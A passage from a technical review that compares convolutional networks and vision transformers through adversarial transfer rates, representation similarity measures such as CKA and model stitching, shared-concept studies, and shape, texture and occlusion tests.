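Liang and colleagues provide the best comparison of directions, because they ran the same class-targeted attacks from five networks and tried the images on the other four. These are the transfer rates for an attack called ODI, in percent. (For DenseNet-121, LeViT and ViT as sources, they added a resizing step that makes little difference.)

| Source | On ResNet-50 | On DenseNet-121 | On Inception-v3 | On LeViT | On ViT |
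|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (source) | 87.0 | 65.9 | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.7 | (source) | 52.8 | 26.9 | 3.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 16.7 | 32.3 | (source) | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| LeViT | 25.0 | 38.3 | 40.9 | (source) | 15.3 |
| ViT | 14.3 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 45.9 | (source) |

Adversarial images made on ViT made ResNet-50 predict the target class 14.3% of the time, almost three times the rate in the other direction (5.1%). Liang and colleagues ran eight attacks in both directions between these two networks, and the rate from ViT to ResNet-50 was higher with every one, so the result doesn't depend on ODI. The asymmetry is even larger between ViT and the other two CNNs.

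Between ResNet-50 and LeViT, transfer was easier from the CNN to the transformer. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 steered LeViT 37.0% of the time, while images made on LeViT steered ResNet-50 25.0% of the time. Liang and colleagues ran nine attacks in both directions between these two models, and all nine also transferred more easily from ResNet-50 to LeViT. But LeViT's images steered DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 more often than those networks' images steered LeViT. The easier direction therefore depends on both the transformer and the CNN.

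Large asymmetries also occur within each family. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 steered Inception-v3 almost four times as often as examples made on Inception-v3 steered ResNet-50. That ratio is larger than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT. Among the transformers, examples made on ViT steered LeViT three times as often as examples made on LeViT steered ViT.

The table is hard to reconcile with the idea that ViT's gradient is a better guide than a CNN's. ViT was the worst of the four sources against each of the three CNNs. Part of this weakness again came from the attack. With Liang and colleagues' own strongest method, attacks built on ViT steered ResNet-50 18.3% of the time, and adding a version of the image with its values scaled down raised the rate to 30.0%. ViT's default training may also make it a worse source than its architecture allows. But since ViT did worse than the CNNs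 as a source, its advantage over them can't come from being a better one.

ViT, however, is consistently the hardest network to transfer to, with the lowest rate in every other network's row. Even LeViT's images steered ViT less often than they steered any of the other ten networks Liang and colleagues tested. If ViT resisted only images from CNNs, LeViT's images should have steered it more often.

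The comparison with LeViT also counts against the frequency explanation. LeViT is a hybrid that begins with convolutions, and in Shao and colleagues' tests, hybrids were nearly as sensitive to fine patterns as CNNs. If that sensitivity made a network a poor source, LeViT should transfer to CNNs less well than ViT does, but it transferred better to all seven CNNs on which Liang and colleagues tested both. They didn't measure LeViT's sensitivity to different frequencies, though, so it may differ from the hybrids Shao and colleagues tested.

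### Can individual differences explain the asymmetry?

A simple model makes it possible to check whether the asymmetry has anything to do with families. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the transfer rate. Suppose the odds for an attack from A to B are

odds(A→B) = r_A · c_B · o_AB,

where r_A is A's strength as a source, c_B is how easily B can be steered, and o_AB is the overlap between the two, which is the same in both directions. Dividing by the odds for the reverse attack removes the overlap:

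odds(A→B) / odds(B→A) = (r_A / c_A) / (r_B / c_B).

Each network then needs only one number, its strength as a source divided by how easily it can be steered. The four pairs that include ViT determine these numbers relative to ViT's, and they predict the asymmetry in the six pairs without ViT:

| Easier direction | Ratio of odds, measured | Ratio of odds, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to LeViT | 1.8 | 1.5 |
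| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| LeViT to DenseNet-121 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| LeViT to Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The model predicts the easier direction correctly in all six pairs, and its predicted ratios are all within a factor of two of the measured ones. The worst predictions involve Inception-v3, whose figure is based on only eight successful images out of 1,000 on ViT. Properties of the individual networks can therefore explain most of the asymmetry, at least for these five networks and this attack.

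The resulting order is ViT, ResNet-50, LeViT, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3. Adversarial examples transfer more easily from each network to those after it than in the reverse direction. This could happen if each network used a subset of the features of the one before it. But then LeViT would use a subset of ResNet-50's features, and DenseNet-121 a subset of LeViT's, so the subsets wouldn't follow the division between transformers and CNNs. So the order doesn't fit the general claim that CNNs use a subset of transformers' features. CNNs could still use a subset of ViT's features, but ViT's resistance to adversarial examples from other networks explains the same rates without that assumption.

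The overlap that cancels out of these ratios still affects the rates themselves. ViT was the worst source against each of the three CNNs but the best against LeViT, ahead of ResNet-50 by 45.9% to 37.0%. With the strongest attack from ViT, the rates were 55 to 75% on the four other transformers and 24 to 55% on ten CNNs. Shared features or similar training could explain why attacks from ViT transfer better to other transformers, but ViT's general strength as a source and its resistance to attacks from other models cannot.

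## Do the internal representations of the two families match?

A transfer rate depends on the source's strength and the destination's resistance as well as on the features the two networks share. Comparing what the networks compute when they process the same ordinary photographs avoids this problem, but it is difficult because their layers have different sizes and their neurons have no natural pairing.

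### How CKA works

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most common measure for such comparisons, looks at which images each network treats as similar. Suppose that both networks process the same m images. Let X hold one layer's outputs in the first network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the same for the second network. The product XXᵀ is an m×m table of how similar each pair of images is in the first network, and YYᵀ is the equivalent for the second. Subtracting the averages of the rows and columns gives two centered tables, K′ and L′, and

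CKA = Σ K′_ij L′_ij / √(Σ K′_ij² · Σ L′_ij²).

This is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. It is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Take four photographs and two invented networks with two neurons each:

| Photograph | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
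| First dog | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second dog | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| First car | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Second car | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

In both networks, the first neuron separates dogs from cars. The second neuron responds to fine grain in A and to shiny surfaces in B. The first dog's similarities to the four photographs are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in A, and 10, 8, −10 and −8 in B. Over all 16 pairs of photographs, the products of matching similarities in A and B add up to 1,296, and the squared similarities in each network add up to 1,312. CKA is therefore 1,296/1,312, or 0.988, although the second neurons are uncorrelated with each other. They have little effect on CKA because a feature's weight grows with the square of its variance. In each network, the second neuron varies a third as much as the first, so it has a ninth of the variance and an 81st of the weight.

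CKA ignores the order of the neurons, any rotation or reflection of the features, and the overall scale, so the two networks that stored fur and ears in different formats would score exactly 1. The score does depend on how strongly features vary relative to one another. Like the gradient cosine, CKA is symmetric, so it can't detect a one-way overlap.

### Which layers correspond

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare two ResNets with four ViTs, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. Most of the networks were trained on the JFT-300M image dataset, so differences in training data don't confound the comparison between the families. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other, including the layers inside each block.

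The lower layers of the two families learned similar representations, but the ViTs reached them in fewer layers. About the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 were similar to about the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32, and the lowest 100 layers of the larger ResNet were similar to about the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. The upper half of a ResNet was roughly similar to the next third of a ViT. The last third of a ViT was less similar to every ResNet layer.

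The last third includes the representation layer, so this result seems to support the 2021 inference. But Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers differ because they mainly work on the class token, which ResNets don't have. They also trained ViTs that average their patches before classifying, as a ResNet averages its maps. In the standard ViT, the upper-layer representation of each patch stayed tied to its place in the image and was a poor basis for classifying the whole image. In the averaging ViTs, these representations were less tied to place and each worked well for classification, as in ResNet-50. Some of the difference between the families may therefore come from how the network produces its final answer rather than from attention.

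The amount of training data also changes the upper layers. Raghu and colleagues compared ViTs trained on parts of JFT-300M with the same architecture trained on the whole dataset. With 3% of the data, the lower layers were already very similar, but the upper layers needed far more data to match, especially in the larger ViT-L/16. Since two ViTs can also differ in their upper layers, a low similarity score between a ViT and a ResNet has to be compared with the scores between ViTs.

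The lower layers differ partly because attention can reach across the image. Each attention layer has several heads, which run separate attention steps in parallel. Raghu and colleagues measured each head's span, the average distance to the patches it takes information from. In the lowest ViT layers, some heads used nearby patches and others used the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads had a wide span. When they compared groups of heads from the first block with the lower ResNet layers, the groups with wider spans were less similar to the ResNet. So only the short-range heads compute something close to a CNN's early features. Whether a ViT learns short-range heads also depends on the data, since ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when they trained on ImageNet alone.

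Another difference is that a ResNet's layers fall into distinct stages, whereas nearly all of a ViT's layers resemble one another. Skip connections, the shortcuts around each block, explain this difference. Raghu and colleagues found that what passes through each shortcut, relative to what the block adds, is much larger in ViTs than in ResNets. The blocks in the first half of a ViT mostly change the patch representations and leave the class token alone, and this pattern reverses in the second half. When the researchers trained a ViT without shortcuts in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it, and removing the shortcuts from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%. Shortcuts therefore affect how gradually a representation changes from layer to layer, but they give little evidence about which patterns the final representation contains.

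### When CKA is misleading

Two unrelated layers can have a high CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the ordinary CKA score rises with the ratio of neurons to images. For two sets of random numbers, it is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of neurons and n the number of images, so 1,000 neurons and 1,000 images give about 0.5. The score rises further when researchers search through many pairs of layers and report only the best match. Raghu and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for the number of neurons, and they showed all pairs of layers, so neither problem should affect their results much.

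Another problem is that architecture can produce similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. If vision models behave the same way, two ViTs could score higher than a ViT and a ResNet even before training.

These problems matter for the platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as networks grow, their representations converge on a common model of reality, whatever their architecture or type of data. Gröger and colleagues retested this on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They estimated the scores chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the images so that the texts no longer matched. They then set any original score below a high percentile of the shuffled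 scores to zero and rescaled the rest.

Before this correction, CKA was higher for more capable language models, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. But the number of an image's ten nearest neighbors shared by both networks still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly place the same images close together, but that the distances between images don't become more similar. Their image models represented each image by a class token, as transformers do, so the result doesn't show whether CNNs converge on the same neighborhoods.

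*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) put several trained image encoders, including a ResNet, into models that predict the results of actions in five simulated control tasks. The versions built on ViTs became more alike during training, while the ResNet version diverged from them. The paper suggests that similar architectures make it easier to reach a shared representation. This is thin evidence about image classifiers in general, though, because it comes from a ResNet baseline and only five simulated tasks.

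CKA's more serious limitation for adversarial transfer is that it measures only how representations vary across photographs. Suppose an attack on network A in the example above raises its grain neuron from 1 to 10 on the first dog without changing its dog-and-car neuron. If A's classifier gives enough weight to grain, the predicted label changes. Network B has no grain neuron, so the attack has no effect on it, even though the CKA of the two networks is 0.988.

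A ResNet and a ViT could have a high CKA score even if adversarial images made for one almost never fooled the other. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* notes that features that vary little across the images contribute little to a similarity score. A small adversarial alteration can still move such a feature much further than ordinary photographs do, because its many tiny changes all push the feature in the same direction, which rarely happens in photographs.

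An attack can also affect both networks when their CKA is low. If A and B shared only the grain neuron and had unrelated first neurons, their CKA would be 16/1,312, or about 0.01, but an attack on the grain neuron would still affect both.

### Images that one network can't tell apart

A stricter test changes the images and observes how the networks respond. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* uses image inversion to turn random pixels into an image that a reference network represents almost exactly like a given photograph. If a second network also represents the two images alike, it shares the first one's invariances, meaning the changes that leave its representation as it was. The score, called STIR, is the CKA between the second network's representations of the photographs and of the altered images:

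STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)), where m₁(X′) ≈ m₁(X).

Swapping the two networks can change the test's result, because m₁ determines which images count as the same. For example, a useless network that gives every image the same representation shares all the invariances of any other network, but other networks don't share all of its own.

These scores are for pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, in both directions. The networks in the first two rows differ only in their random starting weights. In the last row, the first number is for images made with the standard network.

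| Pair | CKA | STIR | Same label on the altered images | STIR in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 14% and 56% | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two standard networks are slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones when measured by CKA, but much less alike when measured by STIR, and they often disagree about the altered images. So even two copies of one CNN can represent photographs almost identically and still respond differently to changes that photographs don't contain. The standard networks shared more invariances in their early layers than in their later ones.

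To measure the worst case, the search also pushed the second network's representation as far as possible from its original while keeping the first network's the same. The score then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained ones. This resembles Nakkiran's attack, which fooled one ResNet-18 but not other ResNet-18s. A search for changes that separate two networks can apparently succeed for almost any pair, so finding one such change is not evidence that their features differ.

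The test covered only CNNs (ResNets and VGGs). The closest cross-family comparison is the representation-targeted attack of 2021, in which ViT and the CNN EfficientNet-B4 had similarly low scores when the standard ResNet-50 was the source. A STIR of 0.3 between a ResNet-50 and a ViT, for example, would suggest a family difference only if two separately trained ResNet-50s scored clearly higher with each other, and so did two separately trained ViTs.

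### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train a small layer between them. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), two models are stitchable if the combined network is about as accurate as the model that supplied the later layers.

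The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses a 1×1 convolution for CNNs, which mixes the channels at each position without combining different positions, and a 768×768 linear map for ViTs. Such layers can stretch features as well as rotate them, so stitching tolerates more differences in format than CKA does.

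CNNs and transformers are awkward to join because CNNs produce grids of maps and transformers produce a sequence of patches. *NinaXander* (2026) traces stitching back to Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected pairs of CNNs, and notes that joining different architectures was still an open problem after that. *ReStNet* (2025) attached the back of a Swin transformer to the front of a ResNet-18, using CKA to choose where, and describes the result as confirmation that stitching across architectures is feasible. But it used ImageNette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes. Telling a church from a parachute takes little information, so this success doesn't show that Swin can use most of what ResNet-18 computes. Swin's staged design probably also makes it easier to join to a CNN than a plain ViT would be.

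Even a perfectly accurate stitched network can be misleading evidence of similarity. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways of training the connecting layer. Task-loss matching trains it to make the final label correct, while direct matching trains it to reproduce the activations that the later layers normally receive. Task-loss matching can succeed by producing activations that the later layers never receive in ordinary use but happen to classify correctly. The paper therefore checks whether the stitched activations are unusual for the receiving network. Its experiments used ten ResNet-18s and ten small ViTs, but stitched networks only within each family.

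*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* found that a close match at the join between two stitched models doesn't guarantee similar final features, particularly when the join is in an early layer. Simple stitching failed between models such as CLIP and DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. Such models are typically all transformers, so a failed stitch between a ResNet and a ViT could not by itself be attributed to the difference between attention and convolution.

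Ordinary stitching also has CKA's main weakness, because the combined network is tested on normal images. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that two networks can score as highly similar under ordinary stitching when they rely on different information. The paper's stricter version also requires the stitched network to share invariances, and similarity then drops more sharply. Those experiments used CNNs such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Results from this version on a ResNet and a ViT would be far more relevant to adversarial transfer than accuracy on ImageNette.

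### Looking for the same features in both families

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for individual neurons that respond to the same things in different networks. Such matches can show which features two networks share, which a single similarity score can't. The paper fed the same images to each network, resized the neurons' activation maps to a common grid and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons over all images and positions. Two neurons counted as a match if each was among the five neurons most correlated with the other.

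The networks included three ResNet-50s, each trained differently, and two ViTs, one of them trained to fill in hidden patches. The paper compared each network's neurons with those of an image generator and kept the generator neurons that had a match in every network. Merging duplicates typically left about 50 concepts, including heads, hands, contours and shading. So some neurons in CNNs and transformers respond to the same patterns in the same parts of an image.

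*Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report what share of a ResNet's or a ViT's features these fifty concepts make up. Each network has thousands of neurons, but the list includes only concepts that appeared in all five classifiers and encoders as well as in the generator. It would leave out features shared by only one ResNet and one ViT.

Later work on transformers suggests that a low share of matching neurons would be hard to interpret anyway. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matching neurons in vision models with up to 5 billion weights. The number grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only three to five times as many matches, and the matching share would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches,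 so the procedure doesn't find many matches in just any network.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to networks having more features than neurons. The most useful features have their own neurons, and the rest are spread over mixtures of neurons. Two networks can mix the same features differently, so the unmatched neurons of a ResNet could encode many features that a ViT also has.

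A sparse autoencoder is a small network that can separate such mixtures by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a long list. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder with a shared list of 6,144 concepts for three models: DINOv2, a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images. It converted one model's activations into concepts, then reconstructed all three models' activations from them. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. For the 100 or so most important concepts, activity in one model coincided with activity in both others 50 to 80% of the time. Across all concepts, the figure was only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

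All three models are transformers, so these percentages don't measure how many concepts transformers and convolutional networks share. They do provide a baseline for how much transformers with different training can differ. DINOv2, for example, had concepts for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes that hardly ever became active in the other two. It would therefore be unremarkable if a ResNet and a ViT with different training shared only a third of their concepts.

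*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* covered far more networks, including 99 CNNs and 51 transformers. It used 22,248 photographs of objects to describe each network's representation layer with 50 dimensions, then calculated how well each dimension matched one in every other network. Corrected for chance, the average match ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network gave a typical ceiling of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from universal.

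The architecture comparison used 64 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including 34 CNNs and 21 transformers. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on how universal a network's dimensions were. This is only indirect evidence about whether each family has its own features. CNNs were the majority in the full collection, so a dimension that all CNNs shared perfectly and no other network had would get a universality score of about 0.61, while one found only in transformers would score about 0.31. If many dimensions belonged to one family, CNNs should therefore have looked more universal than transformers. The lack of a clear gap is mild evidence that few dimensions are family-specific, though the confidence interval is wide enough that architecture could explain up to 29% of the variation.

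The less universal dimensions are probably more relevant to adversarial images. For 78% of the least universal dimensions, people could find no common theme in the images with the highest values. These dimensions varied mostly within object categories rather than between them, yet contributed about as much to a network's similarity structure as the universal ones. Two networks can therefore represent the difference between a dog and a car similarly and still differ in many finer details. Small alterations may also exploit other features that vary too little across photographs to appear among the 50 dimensions.

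Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) make the most direct comparison of features between a CNN and a transformer in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small ViT, both trained on ImageNet and about equally accurate. For each class, they cut the images into patches and broke one network's activations down into ten concepts. They then tried to predict the strength of each concept with a linear formula that used the activations of only a few neurons in the other network. A high correlation between the predicted and actual strengths means that the second network contains the same information, even if it is in a different form.

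The method was first checked on two ResNet-18s trained on bird photographs, some with a pink square added. One network learned to associate the square with a particular species, and the other learned to ignore it. The correlation for the square was close to 0, while other concepts matched well.

Between ResNet-50 and ViT-S, most concepts had correlations above about 0.6. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't give an exact share of concepts found in both. Some concepts that were important to one network's decisions matched poorly. For example, ResNet-50 had a barbell concept that responded to hands lifting weights. The prediction of this concept from ViT-S responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that ViT-S had no separate feature for the hands.

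Comparisons of ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, and of ViT-S with ViT-L, also found concepts with such poor or middling matches. These results show that trained networks can lack each other's important features, but not that attention or convolution is the reason. The method measures how concepts vary across natural image patches, so even a correlation near 1 wouldn't guarantee that an adversarial perturbation changes the concept in both networks.

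## Do the two families rely on the same visual cues?

A network can contain a feature without giving it much weight, so the concepts shared by ResNet-50 and ViT-S don't show that the two rely on the same cues. Researchers have tested this by visibly altering photographs, such as by replacing an animal's fur or by hiding or shuffling parts of the picture, and checking whether the network still gives the right label.

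### Texture against shape

The best-known test gives the network two conflicting cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four CNNs sorted these images into 16 categories. The measure, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

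shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. To the standard ResNet-50, the cat with elephant skin was an elephant.

Convolutional networks can also learn to rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a random painting so that texture no longer predicts the class, and its shape bias was 81%. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs has little need to learn overall shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9×9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of the stylized images.

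In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four ViTs with a BiT ResNet-50 on the conflict test and found a higher shape bias in the ViTs. All five models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so pretraining data can't explain the difference, but model size might, because the ViTs were several times larger. Further training on blurred, noisy and recolored images raised the shape bias of both families.

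*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe et al., 2021) reports the same ranking for DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size, though their training recipes differed. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S had a shape bias of 93% and the ResNet-50 had 81%. This gap of 12 percentage points between the architectures is smaller than the 59 points by which the change of training images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias.

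### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that a choice between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either cue in a normal photograph. They also criticize the images because the transferred texture brings colors and pieces of outline with it, and because it fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape.

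Their own test removes one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape. A 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and conversion to grayscale removes color. The table shows each network's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals:

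| Tested | Type | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | CNN | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | CNN | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
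| DeiT | transformer | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP's ViT | transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that mainly recognized texture should lose little accuracy. But the ResNet-50 with the basic recipe kept only 27.6% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape. The comparison between columns isn't quite fair, because by their measurements the smoothing filter left about half of the texture while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

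Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, and they show a large effect of training. The modern recipe raised ResNet-50's score for local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%, close to ViT's 63.6%. Training matters for transformers too, since CLIP's ViT scored 12 percentage points higher than the ordinary ViT.

DeiT and Swin still did better than every CNN when the test removed local shape. Architecture may be the reason, but these transformers are also larger, with about 87 million weights compared with at most 30 million for the CNNs. The scoring rule also matters, because an answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Without that condition, ConvNeXtV2's score rose from 64.7% to 74.8%.

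All four transformers also beat the basic ResNet-50 in every column, so they seem to be less sensitive to the loss of any single cue. If they had only switched from relying on texture to relying on shape, they should have lost more accuracy than ResNet-50 when shape was missing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic fault in the conflict test. When CNNs could output any of their usual labels, they output the correct shape label for only 4% of the conflict images and the correct texture label for 21%. The shape bias is therefore a ratio between two uncommon results, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

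Kim and colleagues' replacement for the conflict test shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how high the model ranks the correct class among all the labels. On this test, ResNet-50 had practically no preference (0.49 for texture, where 0.5 is neutral), compared with 0.77 on the conflict test. Four kinds of training, including mixed images and distorted textures, significantly increased ResNet-50's shape preference. Architecture also mattered, including within the transformer family. Swin and the hybrid transformer CMT were more sensitive to shape than ViT, which Kim and colleagues attribute to how both designs combine local details into larger structures.

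Other recent results also suggest that training strongly influences which cues a model uses. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a small version of ImageNet, using language to guide training made image encoders rely markedly more on shape and less on texture. According to *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), transformers use shape to separate an object from its background whether they learned from labels, from images alone or from captions. Shape is therefore a robust part of how transformers process images, but CNNs with the same training might use it too.

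### How many parts each network needs

Hiding parts of the picture produces a larger difference. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the 196 patches in each ImageNet picture, DeiT-S still classified 70% correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They attribute DeiT-S's accuracy to attention, which can shift to whatever remains visible. But DeiT's training recipe erases parts of images, so DeiT-S had already been trained on similar pictures.

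ResNet-50 can keep most of its confidence with less than half of the picture intact. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) divided each of 5,000 photographs into a 7×7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of a network's confidence when the rest was blurred. For ResNet-50, about seven of the 49 squares were enough. Its collapse in the blackout test must therefore come from which patches disappear or from the many black holes, which have sharp artificial edges.

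They then removed further squares from each sufficient set and counted the smaller subsets that still gave at least half of the original confidence. A high count means that the evidence adds up gradually, so that losing one part does limited damage. A low count means that confidence falls quickly when a part goes missing. These are averages per image:

| Network | Type | Sufficient sets found | Squares per set | Smaller subsets with half the confidence |
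|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | CNN | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | CNN | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The two families needed similar numbers of squares. DeiT-S needed only 0.4 more than the older ResNet-50, while newer training reduced ResNet-50's number by 1.3. The subset counts differ far more between the families, but ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network without attention, has a count similar to those of the transformers.

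Jiang and colleagues traced most of this difference to normalization, the step that rescales a network's numbers between layers. CNNs usually use batch normalization, which rescales each map separately, while transformers usually use layer normalization, which rescales all the maps together. The team first gave ConvNeXt-T smaller filters and Swin-T smaller attention windows, which lowered their counts to 3,090 and 4,276. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then lowered the counts to 673 and 943, with little loss of accuracy. With batch normalization, a few very active maps dominated the last block, which may explain why losing one part of the picture did so much damage.

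Training can have an equally large effect. Distillation trains one network to imitate another's answers. Distilling DeiT-S from a CNN reduced its count from 2,408 to 468 without changing the normalization. LeViT was also distilled from a CNN, and Liang and colleagues' CNN-made images steered it more easily than any other transformer. If they used the usual weights, LeViT's training could explain this just as well as its convolutions.

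The size of these differences depends on how the experiment hides the squares. With flat gray instead of a blur, Swin-T's subset count fell from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Transformers still had higher subset counts with gray, as they did after retraining with different random seeds. But the claim that transformers need more parts did not hold with gray, because Swin-T needed fewer squares per set than ResNet-50 (7.0 versus 7.7).

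### Do they use the same parts?

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the regions that matter to one network are enough for another. They found the most important regions for one network, gradually revealed them in a blurred picture, and measured the second network's confidence at each step. A score of 1 means this confidence was on average as high as for the full picture, and 0 means it was no higher than for the blurred one.

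| Regions chosen with | On VGG19 | On ResNet-50 (older) | On ResNet-50 (newer) | On ConvNeXt-T | On Swin-T | On DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50 (older) | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.854 |
| ResNet-50 (newer) | 0.778 | 0.821 | 0.923 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.828 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.947 | 0.749 | 0.789 |
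| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.943 | 0.848 |
| DeiT-S | 0.699 | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 1.008 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts and transformers form separate groups that use different features. But the scores between groups are high, mostly around 0.8. Regions chosen with the two older CNNs work well on every network, while regions chosen with newer networks work less well on the older CNNs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older CNNs use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer networks use.

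Some networks choose better regions than others, and some score higher whichever network chose the regions, so the raw scores exaggerate or hide the role of family. With two CNNs and two transformers, subtracting the average score between families from the average within families removes these differences, because each network has the same weight in both averages. For VGG19 and the older ResNet-50 against Swin-T and DeiT-S, the result is 0.845 − 0.786, or about 0.06. For the newer ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T against the same transformers, it is 0.803 − 0.791, or about 0.01.

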